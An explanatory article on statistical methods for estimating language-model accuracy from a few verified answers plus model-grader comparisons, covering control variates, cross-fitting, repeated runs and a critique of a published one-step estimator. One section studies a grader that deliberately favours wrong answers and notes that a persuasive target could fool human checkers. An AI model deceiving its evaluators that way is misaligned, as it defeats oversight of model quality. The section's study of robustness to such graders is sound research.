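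The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let μ be the average proxy over the whole population of questions. It includes all of the grader's biases and may be nowhere near θ. Because both groups of questions come from the same pool at random, P̄_n and P̄_N both average out to μ, and C̄_n averages out to θ. For any fixed λ,

E[θ̂] = θ + λ(μ − μ) = θ.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the grader. A preference for long answers raises both proxy means by the same amount on average, so the subtraction removes it. If the grader chooses at random, the correction is pure noise, but it still averages to zero. Even a grader that tends to prefer wrong answers is useful. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that a negatively correlated measure also reduces the error, because λ can be negative.

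Several fields have developed this estimator separately. In simulation work, the proxy is called a *control variate*, a correlated quantity with a known or well-estimated mean. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its usual name in machine learning. The original version sets λ = 1, so the estimate is P̄_N + (C̄_n − P̄_n), the average prediction plus a correction for the average error, called the *rectifier*. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had both versions, called the *difference estimator* and the *generalized regression estimator*. A different approach estimates the grader's error rates and uses them to solve for θ. This approach matters mostly when an evaluator wants to reuse old verified answers.

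### The best λ and what the comparisons are worth

The two groups of questions are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up:

Var(θ̂) = Var(C − λP)/n + λ²Var(P)/N.

Expanding the first term gives

Var(θ̂) = [Var(C) − 2λCov(C, P) + λ²Var(P)(1 + n/N)] / n.

This is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best value:

λ* = Cov(C, P) / [(1 + n/N)Var(P)].

Substituting it back leaves

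Var(θ̂) = (Var(C)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and correctness. The part in front is the variance of the verified answers alone, and the factor in parentheses is never above 1.

Now take a model with θ = 0.6, n = 200 verified answers, N = 5,000 further questions and ρ = 0.5. The verified answers alone have a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.46 points. The factor is 1 − 0.25 × 5,000/5,200 = 0.76, which lowers the standard error to 3.02 points. To get the same precision without comparisons, the evaluator would need 200/0.76 = 263 verified answers, so the comparisons are worth about 63 more. The value depends heavily on ρ:

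| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Effective sample size | Extra verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 points | 200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.45 points | 202 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.31 points | 219 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 3.02 points | 263 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 2.52 points | 378 | 178 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 points | 904 | 704 |

Because ρ is squared, a mediocre proxy adds little precision. Adding questions also soon makes little difference. With ρ = 0.5, raising N from 1,000 to 5,000 increases the effective sample size from 253 to 263, and no number of further comparisons could raise it above 267. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) expresses this limit as a minimum number of human reviews. To match the precision of n* human reviews, a study needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) of them, however many model ratings it collects.

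N is the number of questions, not comparisons. If the target faces four opponents on each question, the evaluator averages the four results into one proxy. Treating them as four independent observations would make the standard error too small. In the medical plan, with 100 verified answers, 900 further questions and a correlation of 0.4, the comparisons would improve the estimate's precision about as much as 17 more checks by the specialist.

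The choice of λ does not have to be exact. At k times the best value, the estimate keeps a fraction 2k − k² of the reduction in variance that the best value gives. Any λ between half and one and a half times the best value keeps at least three quarters of that reduction. At twice the best value there is no reduction, and beyond that the comparisons make the estimate worse.

When the proxy is a win or a loss, setting λ = 1 can make the estimate noisier than using no comparisons. In the earlier example, where model A is right 70% of the time and faces model B once per question, a win has a correlation of only 0.28 with correctness, and the best λ is about 0.25. With λ = 1, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance would be 58% higher than with no comparisons.

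### Estimating the difference between two models

Comparisons are more useful for estimating the gap in accuracy between two models than the accuracy of either one. For each question, let D = C_A − C_B, which is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The average of D is the gap in accuracy. The proxy, V, is 1 when the grader picks A and −1 when it picks B. The estimator and the proof stay the same, with D in place of C and V in place of P. Gao and colleagues worked out this kind of estimator for machine translation, using differences in automatic quality scores as the proxy, and tested it on six datasets.

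The earlier example has a 10-point gap, with only A right on 25% of questions, only B right on 15% and 60% non-discriminative pairs. The grader has a = 0.85 and no tilt. The pieces of the correlation are:

- Var(D) = 0.40 − 0.10² = 0.39.
- The average of V is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, so Var(V) = 1 − 0.07² = 0.995.
- On discriminative pairs, D × V is 1 when the grader is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of D × V over all pairs is therefore 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and Cov(D, V) = 0.28 − 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.273.

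Together they give ρ² = 0.273²/(0.39 × 0.995) = 0.19. For A's accuracy alone, the same comparisons gave only 0.08.

Most of the remaining noise comes from the 60% of pairs in which the grader must pick a winner even though neither answer is more correct. If the grader reliably reported those pairs as ties, V would be 0 for each of them. The covariance would not change, since the grader's random picks on those pairs contributed nothing to it, but Var(V) would fall from 0.995 to 0.395, which would raise ρ² to 0.48.

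The next table shows the result for 200 questions on which the evaluator has verified both models' answers, plus 5,000 with comparisons only.

| What the grader reports | ρ² | Standard error of the gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 0 | 4.42 points | 200 |
| A winner every time | 0.19 | 3.99 points | 245 |
| Ties on a random 30% of all pairs | 0.13 | 4.12 points | 230 |
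| Ties whenever both answers are correct | 0.35 | 3.60 points | 302 |
| Ties on every non-discriminative pair | 0.48 | 3.23 points | 374 |

A tie option therefore helps only if the grader uses it on the right comparisons. A grader that declares ties at random does worse than one that must always choose. The last row is an upper limit that current graders probably don't reach, since GPT-5 declared ties in only 3.9% of Landesberg's comparisons. But on questions with short final answers, the evaluator can get most of the benefit without relying on the grader's judgment, by setting V to 0 whenever the two final answers match. If correct answers always match, this does at least as well as the fourth row.

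The tilt that reversed the ranking earlier does no harm here. With b = 0.44, the combined estimate still gives A a 10-point lead on average, and ρ² is 0.20, slightly higher than without the tilt.

Verifying both models on the same questions usually helps too. In this example, verifying each model on its own random set of 200 questions would raise the variance from 0.39/200 to 0.45/200 before any comparisons are used. Gao and colleagues proved that neither design is always better, but found that using the same questions was generally better on their translation data.

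### How much a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, when a judge marks each answer as right or wrong, no unbiased estimator using n verified answers and N further marks from the judge can have a lower variance than the estimator above with the best λ. A different formula therefore can't make up for a weak proxy. Even unlimited judgments multiply the effective number of verified answers by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

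The paper's main result applies to judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If the judge's marks agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judgments can at most double the effective number of verified answers.

The judge's agreement with the truth is the share of answers it rightly accepts plus the share it rightly rejects. The model's accuracy is the share the judge rightly accepts plus the share it *wrongly* rejects. Both sums include the rightly accepted answers, so if agreement is no higher than accuracy, at least half of the judge's rejections must be wrong.

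Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The best judge that meets the condition rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.44, so using the judge is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many verified answers. In general, the best judge under this condition gives a factor of 2θ. The factor is therefore close to 2 only for models that are almost always right, and it is at most 1.2 for a model with 60% accuracy.

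High agreement doesn't guarantee even a small gain. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers without reading them, the judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and reports the right average accuracy, but ρ is zero. The evaluator can't rely on that average either, because they would need verified answers to confirm it.

The limit assumes an accuracy of at least 50%, so it does not apply to the hardest tests, such as the set of Erdős problems on which the best system scored 3%. It also assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the target is at answering. If comparing two solutions is easier than producing one, the judge can exceed the limit. For example, when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises from two to four. The limit is also two for a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts, under a similar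 condition.

A win or loss against a single opponent also counts as a judgment that the answer is right or wrong. In the example with models A and B, this judgment is right for 64% of A's answers, which is below A's accuracy of 70%, so the limit applies. The actual gain is far smaller than a doubling because ρ² is 0.08.

Dorner and colleagues found gains below two in nearly all of their tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B exceeded two only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Gains were consistently higher when the tests used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer instead of its single best choice. This raised the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was five percentage points less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the proof of the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the target,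 and the newest models will often have no stronger judge.

### Experiments with human preference as the truth

The closest large experiment with pairwise comparisons is in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025), which estimates win rates, or how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. It uses model graders' preferences as a control variate for human votes. The ground truth is human preference, not correctness, so a persuasive wrong answer that people like counts as a win.

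When automated comparisons are plentiful, the method saves a share ρ² of the human votes. The table shows this share averaged over pairs of models with at least 100 human votes. The reward models are small models trained to predict human preferences.

| Grader | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B (reward model) | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B (reward model) | 8.3% | 7.5% |
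| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B (reward model) | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

Even with the largest saving, 24.8%, the evaluator still needs about three quarters of the human votes. The smallest savings may be slightly too high, because with 100 votes a useless grader would show an average saving of about 1% by chance.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on old human votes, leaving out every comparison that involved the model under evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, this tripled Skywork-8B's saving, and an 8-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-4. An evaluator with old verified answers could try the same approach for correctness.

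The experiment also compared the combined estimate with the grader alone. Zhou and colleagues repeated each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data and measured the error against the average of all the human votes. The combined estimate's error approached zero as they added votes, while using only GPT-4's preferences left a large error that more data would not remove.

These savings may not carry over to estimating accuracy. Human votes between similar answers are partly arbitrary, so even a perfect model of human taste could not predict every vote. Correctness is less arbitrary, so ρ could be higher, but graders may find correctness harder to judge than human preference.

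*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to rankings. It combined a few human comparisons with many made by a model, and gave each model under test a range of possible ranks instead of a single one. Ranges built from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 comparisons alone often contradicted the human ranking. Adding some human comparisons made the ranges more likely to contain the true ranks, although here too people's preferences define the true ranks.

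### Verifying the wrong answers

The proof requires the verified questions to be a random sample, but evaluators have good reasons to want to choose them in other ways. When the answers are themselves proofs, short ones are quicker to check than long ones, and answers on which the grader's comparisons disagree seem the most informative.

Suppose the comparisons are clear-cut on half of the questions and disputed on the other half. The target is right on 75% of the clear-cut questions and 45% of the disputed ones, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Its mean proxy is 0.60 on the clear-cut questions and 0.50 on the disputed ones. An evaluator who verifies only disputed answers finds 45% correct. The correction adds λ times the difference between the mean proxy in the whole pool, about 0.55, and the mean proxy on the verified answers, 0.50. With λ = 0.94, this raises the estimate from 45% to about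 50%, which is still ten points too low. Verifying more disputed answers would make the evaluator more confident in the estimate without correcting this error.

The correction may not help at all if the verified questions were chosen because they are easy to check. If the target is more accurate on short proofs but wins as many comparisons on long ones, the two proxy means will match, and the problem will not show up in the comparisons. Kim makes a similar criticism of studies that validate a model grader on a convenience sample, because agreement between graders and experts can vary widely across types of item.

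The evaluator can still favor disputed answers by giving each one a known chance of verification, π_i, and weighting accordingly. Kim uses an estimator of this kind, which for accuracy becomes the average over all questions of

λP_i + (δ_i/π_i)(C_i − λP_i),

where δ_i is 1 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. On average δ_i/π_i equals 1, so the proxy terms cancel and C_i remains. Every answer needs some chance of selection, including those that look obviously right.

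The proxy also makes the weighted estimate less noisy. In the earlier example, 30 of the grader's 50 favorites and 10 of the other 50 answers were correct, and the evaluator verified each favorite with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.2. With weighting alone, the estimate of the 40 correct answers has a standard error of 6.9. If the evaluator also predicts 0.6 for each favorite and 0.2 for each of the others, the standard error falls to 5.9.

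This estimator needs comparisons on questions beyond those with verified answers; otherwise, the comparisons add nothing. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that, in a similar estimator, the correction cancels for every λ when the two groups contain the same observations.

### Fitting the proxy on the same answers

An evaluator rarely knows the best λ in advance and usually estimates it from the verified answers. The proof then no longer applies exactly, because λ depends on the same sampling error it is meant to correct. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* warns that a guarantee for a fixed weight does not automatically hold for one estimated from the data.

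For a single λ, the resulting bias is tiny. Mani and colleagues derived it exactly for very large N. When the proxy is a win (1) or a loss (0), their formula reduces to λ*(2μ − 1)/n. In the example with models A and B, the bias is less than a tenth of a percentage point even with 20 verified answers. Zhou and colleagues also reused their votes in this way and found no noticeable bias.

The error bars are a bigger concern. The usual formula treats the fitted λ as fixed in advance, so it always gives a smaller variance than the verified answers alone would, even when the proxy is useless. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data with an excellent proxy (ρ = 0.81). With 20 labels, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

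The problem can be much worse when the evaluator trains a flexible model to predict correctness from the comparisons, the length of the answer and other features. If the model memorizes all the verified answers, its predictions on them are perfect, so with λ = 1 the correction C̄_n − P̄_n is zero. The estimate is then the model's average prediction on the other questions, with all of its bias and almost no apparent uncertainty. Choosing whichever of twenty graders does best on the verified answers is a milder form of the same mistake.

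*Cross-fitting* solves this by never using an answer to correct a prediction that it helped to fit. The evaluator:

1. splits the verified answers at random into, say, five groups;
2. fits the predictor and λ on four of them;
3. computes the estimate with the fifth group as the verified sample;
4. repeats this until each group has had its turn, and averages the five estimates.

Within each round, the predictor and λ do not depend on the held-out group, so the original proof applies and the average is unbiased. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that with cross-fitting, as the data grow, the estimate converges to the true value and its error approaches a normal distribution, as the usual confidence intervals assume. They also offer an alternative that fits the predictor once, on all the verified answers, and adjusts the estimated variance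 to account for reusing them.

An evaluator can also avoid splitting by fixing everything before looking at the verified answers, for example by taking λ from an earlier evaluation of a similar model. Dong and colleagues use cross-fitting on larger tests. For very small ones, they ask an existing language model to predict whether each answer is correct, which requires no splitting because that model was not fitted to those answers.

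### Very small verified sets

Estimating λ from a handful of verified answers can reduce precision by more than the comparisons increase it. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for bell-shaped data and a very large N, the method is worthwhile only if the correlation ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2) when the evaluator fits λ on all the labels, or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting in two halves.

| Verified answers | Minimum ρ, λ fitted on all of them | Minimum ρ, two-way cross-fitting |
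|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but correctness is either 0 or 1, so its results are rough guides and may be too optimistic. On the protein data, where ρ was 0.81, the formula predicts that cross-fitting should start to help at about 8 labels, but it took 20.

With two-way cross-fitting and n verified answers, a useless proxy multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% for 20 answers and 2% for 100. An evaluator with 100 answers therefore risks little by using comparisons. With 10, it is probably better to use a fixed λ or no comparisons.

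Small samples also make the 1.96-standard-error interval unreliable, as they do for verified answers alone. If all 20 verified answers are correct, the estimated covariance is zero, so the fitted λ is zero and the comparisons cannot change the implausible standard error of zero. For differences between models, Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that does not rely on a normal distribution. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average, which may also fail when one model is much better.

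### A labeler that tries to mislead

A model grader could recognize which answers are wrong and deliberately favor them. Yue and Vance (2026) proved in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that even a labeler that knows all the true labels and tries to mislead the evaluator cannot bias this kind of estimate. It can only increase the number of verified labels needed for a given precision.

Yue and Vance studied toxic comments rather than correct answers. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you," but 51% of those that contained it four or more times. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often, so the model's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while human ratings showed a slight decline. Yue and Vance therefore designed an audit that uses a labeler's scores to choose which comments people check and to predict labels for the rest. It then uses the human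 labels to correct the predictions.

The proof follows the weighted estimator above and has four conditions:

- Every item has a known, positive chance of verification.
- The random draw is independent of the labeler, so the labeler cannot know which items people will check.
- Each round's predictions and sampling chances depend only on labels from earlier rounds.
- The target is a sum or average with known weights.

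Accuracy meets the last condition, and so does the difference in accuracy between two models. The estimate of a ratio, such as one model's error rate divided by another's, is only approximately unbiased.

Yue and Vance tested the theorem with five artificial labelers, including one that gave the true label for comments near the top of a discussion and the opposite label further down. Their intervals contained the true value 95.5% of the time on average for trends and related measures, and at least 91.4% in every setting. For PPI++, coverage fell as low as 80.0%. Deception was probably not the main cause, because coverage also fell to 80.8% with random sampling that ignored the labeler. Some of their measures give a few comments a very large weight, and a small uniform sample often misses those comments. This problem should be milder when estimating accuracy, which weights every question equally.

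A misleading labeler can still increase the variance of the estimate if its scores determine which items people check, because those scores can lead people to uninformative items. Yue and Vance limit this increase by drawing at least a tenth of each round uniformly at random, which keeps the variance below roughly ten times that of uniform sampling with the same predictions. Verifying a simple random sample avoids this risk because the labeler then doesn't affect which items are selected.

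The theorem covers errors made by the grader, but not those made by the specialist who verifies the answers. If the specialist accepts 10% of the wrong answers from a model with 60% accuracy, the combined estimate will converge to 64%. Specialists should therefore not see the grader's verdict, which could sway them. A target model trained to persuade people is a harder problem, because its wrong answers may fool the specialist as well as the grader.

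## When every question already has an answer key

Some benchmarks have few questions but an answer key for all of them. Marking a model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2025 takes so little work that comparisons cannot usefully reduce it. If there are no further questions without keys, the estimator from the last section reduces to the ordinary score. Comparisons might still help by canceling some of the luck in a single run, which is what Dong and colleagues built their method to do. How much luck there is to cancel depends on where the noise in a score comes from.

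### Noise between questions and within a question

A model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Let p be the probability that it gets a given question right on any one try. The variance of correctness then splits into two parts:

Var(C) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first part is the variance between questions, which exists because some questions are easier for the model than others. The second is the variance within a question, which comes from the model's randomness.

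Suppose a model always gets 44% of questions right, always gets 24% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 32%. Its accuracy is 0.44 + 0.16 = 0.60, so the total variance is 0.24. Randomness in the model's answers to the even-chance questions accounts for 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08 of that, and differences between questions account for the other 0.16. With n = 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points. Removing all of that randomness would lower it only to √(0.16/50), or 5.7 points, because the remaining error comes from which 50 questions happen to be in the test.

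That remainder matters only if the evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy on a wider pool of questions. If the target is just these 50 questions, the only error comes from random variation in the model's answers, and the standard error is √(0.08/50), or 4.0 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, but argues that most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability.

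The split varies widely in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little noise within questions to remove. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found that differences between questions made up 30% to 77% of the variance on GAIA, a test of AI agents, depending on the model. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 45% when that share is 30%, and by 12% when it is 77%.

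Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its outputs vary, to reduce randomness. Doing so changes the model under test and may only shift variance from within questions to between them. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and p, its probability of answering correctly, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeating the questions no longer reduces any of it. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in comparing two models was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, while the total stayed about the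 same.

### Asking the same question again

The obvious way to reduce noise within questions is to have the model answer each question K times and average the results. The variance of the score becomes

[Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K] / n.

For the model in the example, this gives:

| Answers per question | Standard error for the wider pool | Standard error for these 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 4.0 points |
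| 2 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 6.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 12 | 5.8 points | 1.2 points |
| No limit | 5.7 points | 0 |

With an answer key, repeating a question takes only computing time. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) had models answer every GPQA Diamond question 100 times for each prompt it tested. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller suggests reading off the probability it gives to the correct choice, which takes even less computing time and removes all of the noise within questions.

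The evaluator has to average the scores for each question's answers before computing a standard error. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, treating 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for the same 99.

Sampling several answers per question is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so much of the noise between questions cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Wang found that most of the remaining noise is usually within questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points to be statistically distinguishable with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question lowers that threshold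 to 2–4 points.

Repeating a small mathematics test can remove a lot of noise from the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs for nine models run 20 times each, with the largest on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The upper figure is probably a range, because the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. But even 5 points is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

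### The one-step estimator

Dong and colleagues published their alternative to repetition in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference. Unusually, the target model acts as the grader, comparing two solutions written by other models. They hope that a target that picks the better solution is more likely to have answered the question correctly itself.

For each question X, the method works as follows:

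1. The target answers the question, and the key shows whether the answer is correct (C = 1 or 0).
2. Two auxiliary models each write a solution, and the target says which one is better. The two solutions and the preference together form a set, Z.
3. A regression predicts the probability that the target's answer is correct, given the question and the set. This prediction is τ(X, Z).
4. The evaluator repeats step 2 to get M more sets for the same question and averages their predictions. The average approximates m(X), the mean prediction for that question.
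5. The question's adjusted score is C − τ(X, Z) + m(X), where Z is the first set. The estimate of accuracy is the average adjusted score.

Suppose the target answers correctly, the first set predicts 0.80, and the other sets predict 0.70 on average. The adjusted score is 1 − 0.80 + 0.70 = 0.90. The first set made success look more likely than usual for this question, so the method treats the success as partly luck and subtracts the difference of 0.10 from the score.

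The correction, m(X) − τ(X, Z), averages to zero for every question because the first set comes from the same process as the others. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the regression predicts badly. The correction is again a control variate, but its mean comes from further comparisons on the same question instead of on additional questions.

For the regression, the researchers first tried converting the texts to numbers and training a small neural network on them, but they had far too few questions. Instead, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the question, the two solutions and the target's preference, and it output a probability.

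With a perfect regression and unlimited sets, the method lowers the variance per question by

E[Var(τ(X, Z) | X)].

This is how much the predicted chance of success varies between sets for the same question, averaged over all questions. It cannot exceed the variance within questions, which is 0.08 in the example, so the method has the same limit as unlimited repetition, 5.7 points.

### Why separate calls give no gain

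The gain is above zero only if the set carries information about the target's particular answer, beyond what the question already reveals. In the published experiments, it should carry none. The comparison prompt contains the question and the two auxiliary solutions but not the target's own answer. The answer therefore depends on the question and the randomness of one call to the model, while the set depends on the question and the randomness of other calls. Given the question, the two are independent, so

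τ(X, Z) = P(C = 1 | X, Z) = P(C = 1 | X) = m(X).

The right prediction is the same for every set. Its variance for a given question is zero, and so is the gain.

The target's preference may well show that a question is hard for it, but the method subtracts the average prediction for the same question, which removes everything the sets reveal about difficulty. Any remaining signal would have to be about whether one particular answer happened to be correct. A separate call gives no information about that, just as a second toss of a coin known to land heads 70% of the time gives no information about the first.

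The same conclusion follows from how the method labels the sets. With M = 10, each question has eleven sets, and any of them could have been labeled the first because none has a special connection to the graded answer. If the evaluator repeats the calculation with each set as the first and averages the eleven results, the corrections cancel exactly and leave the ordinary score. The correction in any one run therefore comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of which set to label the first.

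A real regression's predictions vary from set to set, so the correction adds noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the variance in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.28, and the standard error on 50 questions rises from 6.9 to 7.5 percentage points.

None of this contradicts the paper's theorem, which guarantees a gain only if the set and the correctness of the answer are dependent given the question. Dong and colleagues say this dependence arises naturally because the target model also helps to produce the set. Sharing a model creates a correlation across questions, since a model that can solve a problem is probably also better at judging solutions to it. But the model is the same in every call, so it cannot make the outcomes of two separate calls on the same question vary together. Only an accident could do that, such as a server fault that cut off both the answer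 and the comparison.

Their simulation does not test the condition because it builds the dependence in. Each simulated answer is the true value plus a random error, ε, and each auxiliary response contains a share of the same error:

answer = X + ε, auxiliary response = X + ρε + η,

where η is separate noise, and ρ is 0.8 for one response and 0.6 for the other. The simulated preference also depends on which response is closer to the graded answer. In a real evaluation, this would mean that GPT-5 mini's solution contained part of a slip that the target made in a different call. The simulation also makes every question equally hard, so there is no variance between questions. With ρ = 0.8, an error variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for η, the paper's formula for a single auxiliary response gives a 41% reduction in variance. With ρ = 0, as separate calls imply, the reduction is zero.

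### Designs that would create dependence

The simplest way to make the comparison depend on the graded answer is to include that answer in the comparison, as in the medical plan. The target could also compare the two auxiliary solutions after giving its own answer in the same conversation, so that it would tend to prefer the solution that agrees with that answer.

The gain from one such comparison would be small. Suppose a grader with a = 0.85 and no tilt compares the target's answer with another model's, and each model has an even chance of being correct on the uncertain 32% of questions. One comparison then explains about 12% of the variance within those questions and lowers the standard error from 6.9 to 6.8 points. A second answer from the target would instead lower it to 6.3. The comparisons would have to explain half of the variance within questions to match a second answer, and 92%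 to match twelve answers.

A more basic problem arises when the prediction depends on the target's answer. The method needs the average prediction for each question, so the evaluator has to collect new answers from the target to calculate it. The key can mark those answers directly, and averaging the marks never gives a higher variance than using the same answers in comparisons. Comparisons that include the graded answer are therefore useful when checking answers takes a lot of time or money, but not when a key is available.

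Some signals, such as the model's confidence when it wrote the answer, take almost no extra computation to collect. They depend on the answer being graded, but they are weak. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, collected 30 answers per question from nine open models and measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong answer to the same question. The best of four methods reached 62%, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, confidence explains about 5% of the variance in correctness on a question that the model gets right half the time.

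The study also explains why a signal can look much better than it is. A model could get easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and report those probabilities for every answer. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in five models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, using certainty scores calculated from the probabilities of the words each model wrote. For every model and every measure of certainty, the scores were better at showing which questions were hard than which answers were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, they could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

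### Results on three benchmarks

The one-step estimator did well in Dong and colleagues' experiments, despite the argument against it. They tested ten models on part of each benchmark and treated each model's score from one run on the full benchmark as its true score. GPT-5 mini wrote both auxiliary solutions in one setup, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of them in the other. The table gives the average distance from the full-benchmark score, calculated from the published estimates.

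| Benchmark | Questions used | Ordinary score | One-step, GPT-5 mini only | One-step, two auxiliary models | Estimates that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 20 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.7 points | 16 of 20 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | 17 of 20 |

The four failures on AIME involved two models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their ordinary scores on the 15 problems equaled their full scores, so any correction was bound to make the estimate worse. On GSM8K, two estimates moved further from the full score and one stayed equally far. The paper lists only one of these three as a failure, but its other figures show that the improvements it gives for the other two are mistakes. Dong and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to the average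 error, not to each estimate.

They also ran four robustness checks on AIME with five of the models. In separate checks, they replaced one auxiliary model with QwQ-32B, drew a different set of 15 problems, used 25 problems, and told the target to judge the solutions only by whether the final answer was correct. All 20 estimates moved closer to the full score. However, the first and last checks had the same ordinary scores as the main experiment, so those two checks probably reused its questions and answers and had the same errors to correct.

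A correction unrelated to chance variation in the answers would move an estimate toward the truth only about half the time. The correction here did so in 53 of 60 cases. The cases are far from independent, because all ten models answered the same questions and both setups used the same answers, but the result is still better than the theory can explain.

The size of the improvement is also hard to explain. A score on 50 questions differs from the score on all 198 mainly because the 50 may be easier or harder than the rest. The correction averages to zero on every question, however hard, so it cannot fix that. In theory, it can only remove luck from the 50 answers. If those answers came from the same run as the full score, removing all of that luck would shrink the typical error by 12% for the model in the example. Even if every question were equally hard, so that all of the error came from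 luck, the limit would be 42%. The reported error on GPQA Diamond shrank by 56% in one setup and 58% in the other. An estimator that also used comparisons on the other 148 questions could produce improvements like these, but the published algorithm uses only the questions in the sample.

In their conference slides, Dong and colleagues motivate the method with a benchmark that regularly changes its questions. One model's monthly accuracy on it ranged from 23.1% to 47.8%. Changes in the questions probably explain much of that range, and the estimator cannot remove that noise.

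### The test against repeated answers

Dong and colleagues also compared their estimator, which used one answer and 11 comparisons per question, with repetition, which used 12 answers per question. They did this for five models and both setups.

| Model | All 198 questions, one answer | 50 questions, one answer | 50 questions, 12 answers | 50 questions, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 91.2%, 89.8% |
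| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 85.6%, 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9% | 94.0% | 83.2% | 88.8%, 90.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.3% | 88.0% | 79.5% | 85.8%, 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 80.6%, 81.4% |

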